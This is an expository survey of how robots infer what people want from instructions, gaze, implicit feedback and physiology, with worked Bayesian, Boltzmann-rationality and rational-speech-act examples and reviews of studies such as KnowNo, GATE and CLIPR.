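# Inferring what people mean and want from language, social signals and physiology in human-robot interaction

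## What a robot observes and what it is trying to infer

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that share a task or a space with people. A good part of it concerns inference, because the robot has to act on what a person wants and no sensor measures that directly. For example, a thirsty person might come into a kitchen where a robot can pass them either a mug or a glass from the counter. The robot must work out which one to pick up using a microphone, a camera and perhaps a wristband that reports the person's pulse.

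In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025) put a robot arm at a table with eight to ten household objects on it. A person who sees the table only on a monitor asks aloud for one of the objects, while a camera above the monitor tracks where on the screen the person is looking. Software finds every object that fits the spoken name and picks the one the person looks at most, and the arm fetches it.

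Unimate, the first modern industrial robot, started work on a General Motors assembly line in 1961, and its job didn't require it to infer what anyone wanted. *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (Mavridis, 2014) dates the first conversational robots to the early 1990s. One of them, MAIA, carried objects in response to simple spoken orders. These robots accepted a small, fixed list of commands and could detect almost nothing of a person's gestures, facial expression or tone of voice.

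A *channel* is a kind of observable evidence about a person, and channels fall into three families: language, nonverbal social behaviour and physiology. Language, spoken or typed, is the most direct way for a person to state a goal or a condition. Nonverbal social behaviour includes gaze, gesture, posture, facial expression and tone of voice. It carries spatial information, such as which object a person means and where it is, along with hints of attention and mood. Physiology includes the activity of muscles, heart, skin and brain, from which researchers try to estimate effort, stress and attention. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) compares this exchange to a communication line, with the person as a noisy sender and the robot as the decoder. The comparison is useful up to a point,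 but much of what the robot decodes is information the person did not intend to send.

### Intent, preference and value

"What the person wants" can refer to an intent, a preference or a value. *Intent* is the goal a person is pursuing now, such as getting the mug they are reaching for. *Preference* is how a person ranks the options in a given kind of situation. For example, they may usually pick mugs over glasses for a morning drink. *Value* is what a person considers worth pursuing or respecting across situations, and would endorse on reflection, such as not wasting water.

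A person's intent can go against their preference because of a value they hold. Suppose someone who prefers mugs reaches for a glass because the mug is dirty and washing it would use water. Their intent is to use the glass, their preference for mugs is unchanged, and the value they place on saving water explains the difference. A robot that recorded only the reach would have the intent right, but it would have misleading evidence about the preference and no record of the value.

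In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that cases like this are normal. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out those reasons and values. They criticize the widespread habit in AI research of treating preferences as an adequate representation of values. The difficulty was already known in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* listed ways of learning values "ranging from asking, to watching, to scanning", and named as an unsolved problem how to distinguish a person's narrow, instrumental aims from the fundamental ones behind them.

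Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes finer distinctions. He asks the moral question of what an AI system *ought* to be aligned with, but his six candidates are also things a robot might try to infer. The kitchen examples here are not his.

Gabriel starts with instructions, where the machine does what the person tells it to do. A robot that takes "fetch the mug" literally might bring it dirty, or empty out someone else's coffee first. Gabriel's own example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it. With expressed intentions, the machine instead does what the person meant, which here is presumably to bring a clean mug that nobody else is using. Gabriel regards this as a serious technical challenge, since it may take a full model of human language and of the culture that gives words their implied meaning. Even a machine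 that understands the person's intention can do harm, because the intention itself may be foolish or harmful.

Revealed preferences are those a person shows through behaviour. The robot has watched for a month and seen the person take the mug from the shelf most mornings. This approach requires no questions and uses data the robot can get, but Gabriel raises many objections to it. People choose things that hurt them, they hold preferences about how *other* people should live, and those who have had little may have learned to ask for little. Behaviour also covers only the choices that come up, so a month of breakfasts doesn't show what the person would want in a kitchen fire. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or showing anything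 about their values.

Informed preferences are what the person would want if rational and well informed. If the mug has a crack that the person has not noticed, the informed preference is for the glass. Observation alone can't establish this, because somebody has to correct the observed preferences before the machine acts on them, and Gabriel points out that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. Interests are what is objectively good for the person, which might mean drinking less coffee. A machine aligned with values, the last category, does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or the society. Gabriel adds that in practice a machine could align only with people's *beliefs* about value. The water example uses "value" in a similar sense, to mean what this person thinks is worth respecting, whether or not the person is correct.

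The robot has less evidence for the items further down the list. A microphone can record an instruction, but no sensor can measure what someone would have wanted if they had noticed the crack.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Signals also differ in whether the person is trying to tell the robot anything. *Explicit feedback* is a signal the person gives to inform the robot, such as "the mug, please", a rating or a button press. *Implicit feedback* is a signal the person does not intend to inform the robot but that the robot uses as evidence, such as a frown as the gripper closes on the glass.

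Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write of people "leaking" information about what they want. Someone who shoves a robot arm aside wants it out of the way now, but the shove is also evidence about where the arm should not go in future. Shoes in a neat row by the front door are evidence too, because somebody made the effort to line them up. In an experiment described in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a decoder turned human neural responses into a running score for a simulated robot arm learning to move objects past obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one that received only sparse rewards, and about as well as one with a dense reward signal.

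A signal is explicit if the person intends it to communicate something and implicit if they don't, and the same channel can carry both kinds. For example, a camera records the same gaze whether a person is looking at a mug to point it out or staring at it while thinking about something else.

### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Wants cause signals (along with much else), and the robot has to go from the signal back to the want. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this:

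$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{signal}) \;\propto\; P(\text{signal} \mid \text{want}, \text{context}) \times P(\text{want})$$

The last term, the *prior*, is how probable each want was before the signal arrived. The term before it, the *observation model*, is the assumed probability of each signal given what the person wants and the context. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". One computes the product for every candidate want, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

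Suppose the robot has no evidence yet about whether a person wants the mug or the glass, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The designer assumes that people who want the mug glance at it first with probability 0.7, and that people who want the glass glance at the mug first with probability 0.3. The person then glances at the mug first. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that glance gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the mug and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the glass. Dividing 0.35 by the sum of the two, 0.5, gives the mug a probability of 0.7 after one glance. Evidence from other channels can be added by further multiplication, subject to conditions that often fail.

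Priors matter. If this person takes the glass nine mornings out of ten, the probability that they want the mug after the same glance is only 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. The robot can at least improve its prior by keeping count. The observation model is less secure, because the 0.7 and the 0.3 were chosen arbitrarily. Suppose that the mug is bright red, and that people who want the glass look at the mug first 60% of the time. Then the glance raises the probability of the mug only from 0.5 to 0.54. Or suppose that the mug is full of hot tea and stands just in front of the glass. Someone reaching for the glass now has good reason to look at the *mug*, to avoid knocking it over. If the probability of this glance is 0.3 when the person wants the mug and 0.6 when they want the glass, the probability of the mug falls from 0.5 to one third. The robot would now choose the glass after the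 same glance, because it assumes a different reason for looking at the mug.

Accurate sensing doesn't supply that assumption either. Chen and colleagues tested their gaze tracker on its own, with three participants and 50 scenes of nine objects each. It identified the right object in 249 of 300 trials, or 83%, which is a decent result from an ordinary view of the face, since random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. But the experimenters had told each participant which object to look at, so the 83% measures how well the system locates a gaze. It doesn't measure how often a person who wants a mug looks at the mug, which is the 0.7 in the kitchen example. A real observation model needs both probabilities. If we apply the 83% to the kitchen (crudely, since two objects should be easier to tell apart than nine), the probability of a *recorded* glance at the mug when the person wants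 the mug is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.63, and the robot's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

### Reward functions and Boltzmann rationality

Nobody can specify by hand the probability of every signal for everything a person might want, so researchers often derive the observation model from a general assumption about how people choose. This derivation requires two more definitions.

A *reward function* is a numerical score over states or actions that stands for what the machine should bring about. Jeon and colleagues define it over trajectories, meaning whole courses of robot behaviour: passing the mug might score 1 and passing the glass 0. *Boltzmann rationality* is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

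$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the option that the person chooses, $r$ is the reward function, and the sum runs over all the options available. The number $\beta$, which is zero or greater, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. With a reward of 1 for the mug and 0 for the glass, the person takes the mug with probability 0.73 at $\beta = 1$, 0.88 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 5$, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the choice becomes perfectly reliable. (The 0.7 and 0.3 of the glance correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.85, if one treats looking as a choice and gives looking at the wanted object one extra point.)

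With Bayes' rule, the robot can use the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally probable, one that favours the mug by a point and one that favours the glass by a point, and the person takes the mug. At $\beta = 2$, the probability of the mug-favouring function rises to 0.88. At $\beta = 0$, it stays at 0.5, because the formula treats the choice as random. The value of $\beta$ therefore sets both how much error the robot expects from the person and how much it learns from each choice. If $\beta$ is too high, the robot will draw a firm conclusion from one absent-minded reach.

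The scheme is attractive because it covers many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues show that it can handle comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, sentences and even switching the robot off, provided that one specifies which options the person was choosing among and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. For example, a person who hits the off switch could have let the robot continue. If the robot treats these as the two options, it can infer that stopping scores higher than whatever it was about to do. The difficulty is that usually nobody has specified the options. If the glass was in the dishwasher, the person could only take the mug, and a robot that assumes both were available will infer a preference that the person never showed.

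The formula has theoretical as well as practical support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites its use in explaining how people bet and how they look at advertisements, as well as a derivation in which Boltzmann choice is the best available policy for someone who starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which action is most rewarding. But under the formula, adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others, a problem the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a person is indifferent between a mug and a glass, so that each has probability one half. If someone puts a second, identical mug on the counter, the formula gives each of the three objects probability one third. The chance of the person taking a mug rises to two thirds, even though their preferences haven't changed.

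A worse problem is that human error is partly systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic departures from the best choice, such as loss aversion and sensitivity to how options are framed. If a person takes whichever vessel is nearer, and the mug is always nearer, the robot will conclude that the person likes mugs, and more data will only make it surer. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour even when the researchers know the reward, then it is impossible to infer the right reward from that behaviour. People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the Boltzmann formula, but stresses that it models a failure to optimise and does not account for learning. Somebody who opens three wrong cupboards in an unfamiliar kitchen still has definite wants, but a model with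 a fixed $\beta$ would treat the search as carelessness. The paper therefore adds a separate assumption that the learner's own estimate of the reward converges on the true one over time.

### What to ask of each channel

Because inference depends heavily on the observation model, it makes sense to examine each channel by asking what its observation model would need to include. It would need to cover what causes the signal, since a fast pulse may come from irritation with the robot or from climbing stairs. Separately, it would need to cover what the signal is *about*, since a frown may show genuine displeasure with the radio rather than with the robot.

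Signals also differ in timing. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a survey of robots in close physical contact with people, notes that gaze and muscle activity often precede visible movement, and that electrodes on the skin pick up muscle activation before the person exerts any measurable force. A robot arm needs time to move, so even a short lead is valuable. A frown at the wrong vessel comes after the robot has picked it up, so it is useful mainly for next time. The early signals vary a good deal between users and can degrade with fatigue and sweat, so the survey recommends treating them as supporting evidence rather than definitive measurements.

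Finally, signals differ in how much control the person has over them. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe physiological signals as markers that people cannot consciously control. This is roughly true of skin conductance but less true of muscle activity, which they include, since people can clench a fist at will. People can use a signal they control to correct the robot or to mislead it. A signal they cannot control is harder to fake, but they also cannot hold back what it reveals, and they may not know that the robot is reading it.

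## What an instruction tells a robot

People control their speech more than any other signal, and an instruction is about as explicit as feedback gets. A robot still has to interpret it, starting with what the words refer to. *Grounding* means linking words to objects, places and actions. In an example from Lagomarsino and colleagues, a person says "be careful with that". The robot must find the object that "that" refers to, decide what being careful means for this object (keeping a full glass level, say, or holding a hot pan away from people), and change its movements to match. With "put that over there" it must also find a place, and with "do this after you finish" it must work out when to act. The robot can often work out which object the person means from their glance, but not how to be careful with it.

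### From hand-built parsers to models that output movements

For a long time programmers did the grounding by hand. They wrote a parser that turned a sentence into a structured command such as *fetch(mug)*, and they linked each symbol to an object detector or a movement routine. This still works where the vocabulary is small. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) used handwritten text patterns in a game with three colours to match the different words people use for a colour, such as "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet". A kitchen has too many objects, with too many names for each, for anyone to write such a list.

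Large language models made the list unnecessary because they had already learned from text how people use words. In SayCan, presented by Ahn and colleagues in 2022, a language model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and the system weighted each rating by a separate estimate of whether the robot could carry out that skill from where it stood. The robot could respond to "I spilled my tea" by fetching a sponge, although the speaker had not given a command or mentioned a sponge. The language model only planned, and separately trained controllers moved the arm.

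A *vision-language-action model* does both jobs in one network. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *Failing Forward* (2026) traces these models from RT-2, PaLM-E and Octo to π0 and π0.5. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned to relate pictures to text, and many add a component that turns its internal representations into actions. They hope that the network's training on language will carry over to the robot's movements. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*) presented the newest model from the company Physical Intelligence as "a steerable generalist robotic foundation model".

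It is less clear how far instructions steer such models. *LangForce* (2026) compared a representative model with a copy that never received instructions in training or testing. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the copy without them 44.6%. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image alone was nearly enough to determine the task. If a scene with a mug beside a coffee machine always comes with the same task, training does little to make the network use the instruction. A success rate of 47.8% on this benchmark is therefore hardly any evidence that the model follows instructions, though the comparison doesn't prove that it ignores them.

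A better test would change the instruction and keep the scene the same. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark for this kind of failure, and describes poor language following as prevalent. It proposes combining the model's actions with those of a policy that receives visual input but no instruction, in a way that gives the instruction more influence. The paper reports consistent improvements on the benchmark and with real robots.

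Other work traces the problem to more than one part of the system. *RoboFollow* (2026) tested the vision-language part separately from the movements and found that it often misinterpreted the scene. Even when the interpretation was correct, the part that generates actions often failed to produce the right behaviour. If so, a stronger language component would fix only part of the problem.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction about what to do from following one about *how* to do it. A robot may fetch the mug on request but ignore "by the handle" or "a bit slower". The paper hypothesizes that the training data are responsible. Standard datasets attach a single sentence to a whole episode of movement, and the sentence typically describes only the task, so a model can treat it as a label for the task. This matters for inference because corrections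 halfway through a movement are among the most informative things people say to a robot.

### Literal and intended meaning

A robot can ground every word correctly and still miss what the speaker meant. Suppose a white mug, a white bowl and a green mug are on the table, and a person says "the white one". The words fit the white mug and the bowl equally well, but many people would lean towards the mug, because somebody who wanted the bowl could have said "the bowl".

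The *rational speech acts* model makes this reasoning exact. It comes from the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, who published an early version in 2012, and it treats the choice of words as a choice like any other. It starts from an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows only which words are true of which objects and divides belief equally among the objects that fit. With four possible descriptions and no prior reason to expect one object over another, the literal listener's probabilities are:

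| | "the white one" | "the green one" | "the mug" | "the bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White bowl | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green mug | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The next step is to model a speaker who wants this listener to pick the right object and chooses each description with probability proportional to its chance of success. For the white mug, "the white one" and "the mug" both succeed half the time, so the speaker uses each with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. For the white bowl, "the white one" succeeds half the time and "the bowl" always does, so the speaker says "the white one" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

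Finally, a *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule with that speaker as the observation model. On hearing "the white one", this listener gives the white mug a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6 and the white bowl 0.4. The mug's extra 0.1 comes entirely from what the person could have said but didn't.

The speaker here is Boltzmann-rational, with the logarithm of the listener's probability of success as the reward and $\beta = 1$. A more careful speaker with $\beta = 2$ would raise the probability of the mug to 0.71, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The probability also depends on what else the speaker could have said. It drops from 0.6 to 0.56 if the speaker might also have said "the white mug" or "the white bowl" and longer phrases take no extra effort. So a robot that uses this model must guess which phrases came to the person's mind, just as a robot that learns from choices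 must guess which options the person had.

### What an utterance reveals about reward

The words that identify an object for one task often also contain a reason that will apply to later tasks. Suppose there are two glasses and the left one has a crack. "The right one" and "the one without the crack" identify the same glass, but if somebody swaps the glasses, only the second phrase still identifies the uncracked one.

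Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both kinds of information. Their example is a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. A system that looked only at the chosen flight might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The customer mentioned the airline, however, and not the price, so the airline probably matters more, and the customer may still prefer to pay less. The model assumes that speakers mix two aims:

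$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here $u$ is the utterance, $\theta$ is the set of weights in the person's reward function, and $M$ is the current situation (the flights on offer). The action term is high for utterances that would lead a listener to choose the best flight in this situation. The reward term is high for utterances that describe the person's preferences in general. $\alpha$ sets how "nearsighted" the speaker is, from 1 for someone who only wants this flight booked to 0 for someone who only describes their tastes. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each $\theta$ after each utterance.

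To test this, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player received a secret reward function with a weight for each of eight flight features, such as carrier, price and number of stops, and described the best of three flights to a partner. In later rounds, the flights changed but the reward function stayed the same, and the partner could either guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned more points if the partner hadn't asked, which gave the first player a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some players wrote only "jetblue one", while others described all their preferences about airlines, price and layovers.

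They then measured how often the inferred reward function picked the best flight in a thousand new sets of three, where random guessing would succeed a third of the time. Learning only from the flights that people referred to gave 52.8%, learning only from the descriptive content of their words gave 57.8%, and combining the two, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, gave 59.1%. For comparison, a learner that knew three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. Language was most useful early on, because people tend to mention their most extreme preferences. Choices became more useful relative to language over the rounds, because people tend to repeat themselves, whereas each new choice of flight carries some information about every feature.

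Combining the sources improved on the descriptive reading alone by only 1.3 percentage points, partly because a fixed $\alpha$ can't fit everybody. Someone who says "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be using the name to identify a flight. When Lin and colleagues let the system use whichever reading would turn out better in each round (which no real robot could know), accuracy rose to 62.9%. The evaluation also favored the method, because it used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, and the players were expressing weights that the researchers had given them. People describing their own preferences may be vaguer, or wrong about them.

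Sumers and colleagues studied what people say after a robot has acted. In their game, a learner steered a robot around a field to collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. A teacher who could see the values watched for eight seconds and then sent a chat message. The researchers recruited 104 pairs, who played ten rounds each, and sorted the teachers' messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback, such as "yellow is bad", in 34%, and imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better", in 6%. Much of the older research on language for robots concerns commands, but these teachers rarely gave any, presumably because describing a good object was easier than spelling out the best route.

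The method that Sumers and colleagues built for a machine learner splits each message into a sentiment score and the features that the sentiment is about. "Yellow is bad" gives a negative score for yellow. For "top left would have been better", the positive score goes to whatever objects were in the top left corner, and for "good job" it goes to everything the robot has just collected, including things the teacher didn't care about. The learner then looks for the weights that best explain the scores, by linear regression:

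$$\text{sentiment} = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ lists the features that the message refers to and $w$ holds the value of each feature to the teacher.

A "pragmatic" version of the learner added two rules about how people talk. If a message names something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", the learner treats it as praise. If a message leaves out a feature, the learner lowers that feature's weight, on the assumption that people mention what is important. In live games with 148 new participants, the literal version earned an average of 34.7% of the highest possible score, a neural network trained on the earlier conversations earned 35.0%, and the pragmatic version earned 42.8%. The two rules closed most of the gap between the literal version and human learners, who had earned 44.3% in the original games. The humans had some help, since they could see their score and the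 machines could not.

### When people don't speak as the model assumes

Both studies gave the speakers a reason to be informative, but someone busy cooking may not be thinking about what the robot can learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a literal person is teaching it or to interpret a teacher literally.

The objects on the table can illustrate their answer. Suppose a literal speaker says any true description at random, so that somebody who wants the bowl says "the white one" half the time. A cooperative speaker follows the rational speech acts model with $\beta = 1$. A literal robot tosses a coin between the objects that fit, and a pragmatic robot takes the more probable one. If each of the three objects is equally likely to be the target, the robot fetches the right one this often:

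| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative speaker | 72% | 78% |
| Literal speaker | 67% | 67% |

The outcome is best when the speaker is cooperative and the robot expects cooperation. But the literal robot does better with a cooperative speaker (72%) than the pragmatic robot does with a literal speaker (67%). A cooperative person says "the bowl" more often, which helps any robot, while a pragmatic robot with a literal speaker treats an accidental choice of words as meaningful. The two robots tie in the bottom row because the priors are equal. If people want the bowl 40% of the time and each mug 30%, the literal robot gets 67.5% with a literal speaker and the pragmatic robot gets 65%.

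Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal robot does. A person starts teaching the literal robot to improve the result, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so swapping in the pragmatic robot can't help. Together, these comparisons show that the literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as the pragmatic robot with a literal person.

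They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who walked a figure across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. The robots had to infer from each route which of the three tile colours were dangerous. One group of participants knew that a learner would study their route. With this group, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the theory predicts that it should do better. The difference was not statistically significant. One reason for the result was that people varied: the teaching model described only 70% of this group better than the literal model did. Simulations suggested that this variation accounts for only part of the shortfall. A mixture of the two models predicted the routes much better than either alone, but it didn't help the robot infer the reward, because a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at distinguishing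 their reasons.

Milli and Dragan studied movements on a grid, not sentences. In the live conversations studied by Sumers and colleagues, the pragmatic learner clearly beat the literal one. The two findings are compatible because Sumers and colleagues used two mild rules and tuned their strength on data from the same game, while Milli and Dragan tested a detailed theory of how people plan a lesson. A robot can probably assume that "pink circles" is praise, but it has less reason to draw a firm conclusion from the exact phrase a hurried person happened to use.

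### Asking instead of guessing

If a robot gives the white mug a probability of only 0.6, it does better to ask "the mug or the bowl?", if it can, than to act on its guess. But questions take time and try people's patience, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. It can't just rely on a language model's own confidence. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without special guidance overestimate their ability to make sense of vague commands, and often produce results far from what the person wanted.

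*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses a rule with a statistical guarantee. In the paper's example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

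A method called *conformal prediction* decides which options to keep. The researchers collect perhaps 400 example scenarios and label the correct option in each. For each scenario, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. If the user accepts failure in 15% of cases, they sort the scores from low to high and take the 341st, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. If this score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one. When it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

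The guarantee comes from counting positions. If a new scenario is drawn from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%, and in those cases the correct option is among the ones the robot keeps. Nothing in the argument requires the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model just leads to more questions. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously, so that the promise holds with 99% probability for the particular set of examples in use.)

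In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked questions. It asked for help in 67% of trials. With a simpler rule, it planned equally well but asked in 81%. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's tastes, the robot completed 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, but asked at least once in 92%. KnowNo's 85% target in the kitchen is an average over all scenarios, so the remaining 15% could include every case with a metal bowl. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of tasks because it often couldn't carry out plans that were acceptable.

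*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this last weakness. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model describe the results. These descriptions become the options in the multiple-choice question, along with "none of the above". If only one description passes the conformal test, the robot acts, and if several options pass, it asks. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot can't yet do what the person wants, so it requests a physical correction and learns from it.

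Yuan and colleagues also found a way to make the model less overconfident. Suppose the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. A vision-language model will readily choose one of them. The method has the model first list the possible intentions (the person is right-handed, or left-handed), then judge each movement against each intention and add up the results. The left-handed possibility then shifts some probability to "none of the above". Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked badly because it made the robot treat nearly every instruction as ambiguous and ask almost every time. On ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over the same kind of system without calibration. That is three more successes in 20 ambiguous trials per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

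A good question also has to separate the remaining candidates. If someone asks for "the white one" and the robot sees a white mug and a white bowl, it should ask "mug or bowl?" rather than ask about colour. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, have the robot ask about the visual attribute that would reduce its uncertainty most. They add that earlier methods did not take enough account of how easily people can answer, and that a hard question can lead to a wrong answer and another round of dialogue. Wrong answers also undermine KnowNo's guarantee. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to work out what "that" refers to from the other evidence it has, and asks only if this fails.

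### What nobody says

Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the person wants the white mug, which is half full of tea. The shortest path to their hand passes over an open laptop. The robot takes that path, tips the mug a little and spills tea into the keyboard. People who ask for a mug don't add "and don't spill it on the laptop", because any human helper would know not to.

The rational speech acts model shows why the instruction couldn't have helped. People say "the white one" to distinguish the white mug from the other things they think the listener might fetch. They are equally likely to say it whether or not they care about the laptop, so by Bayes' rule, hearing it shouldn't change the robot's estimate of whether they do. The pragmatic learner of Sumers and colleagues would do worse, because it lowers the weight of anything a message leaves out. That rule was sensible in a game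 where teachers had a reason to name whatever mattered, but in a kitchen, people may leave the most important things unmentioned because everyone takes them for granted.

A question would help only if the robot had a reason to ask it. KnowNo asks when it can't decide between options, and here there may be only one option, "bring the white mug", with a probability close to 1. Ren and colleagues could include the metal bowl in their tests because they already knew that metal is dangerous in a microwave. Yuan and colleagues' system improves on this by predicting the results of a movement, but its guarantee assumes that the descriptions of those results are faithful. The description "the robot hands the person the white mug" would fit the instruction perfectly but leave out the tea in the keyboard.

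## What people say they prefer and value

People are sometimes wrong about what they want, so a robot can understand a sentence exactly as the speaker meant it and still learn something false. For example, someone may sincerely say "I always drink from a mug" but reach for a glass whenever the drink is cold.

The robot should still listen, since language can convey things that other channels can't. A glance can pick out an object in the room, but a sentence can also state a condition ("mugs for hot drinks"), an exception ("but not the blue one") and a reason ("it was my grandmother's"). The reason also applies to things the speaker never listed, such as the grandmother's teapot. People can also say in advance what the robot should do in situations that have not occurred, such as a kitchen fire.

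Language is also fast, because a person who knows the rule a robot should follow can state it in one sentence. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studied robots that instead show a person two or more possible movements and ask which is best. Comparisons avoid the need for demonstrations, which are often poor because robot arms are hard to steer, but each one gives little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so a robot needs at least three such choices to identify one of eight equally probable rules, even if it picks every comparison perfectly.

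### Letting the machine ask

People rarely know the rule in that form, and writing it down requires them to think of every situation in which it might matter. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduces GATE, a method in which a language model does part of this work. The model uses a short description of the task and the conversation so far to generate a question intended to be as informative as possible. The person answers in their own words, the answer is added to the transcript, and the model generates another question. Later, the model uses the whole transcript to predict what the person would say about a new case.

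The researchers tried open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions and questions about an *edge case*, such as whether a starving person may steal a loaf of bread that would otherwise go to waste. They recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed some participants, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or (for articles only) labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 0.8 for "yes" earned 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

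Interviews did better than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three areas, although the difference for bread was not statistically significant. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. Each method had only 19 to 31 participants in each area, so the results are decent evidence that questions help but weak evidence about which kind is best.

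GATE stores what it has learned as a raw transcript, which the model must reinterpret for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns the user's answers into a short list of written rules. CLIPR starts from sample requests and looks for ways the acceptable options differ, such as the temperature or sweetness of a drink. It asks about any differences the conversation has not settled, then writes the rules. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules fit past decisions at least as well as the old ones.

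On AmbiK, a set of ambiguous kitchen requests, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for GATE and 50.3% for a model that knew nothing about the person. On Housekeep, a tidying dataset, the figures were 47.8%, 33.8% and 28.0%. A model that saw a few sample requests with the right answers, but had no conversation, did almost as well as CLIPR on AmbiK (82.8%) but scored only 38.1% on Housekeep. In these tests, the feedback on each decision came from the datasets' labels. CLIPR also outperformed the alternatives in Hyk and Saisubramanian's study with 30 people.

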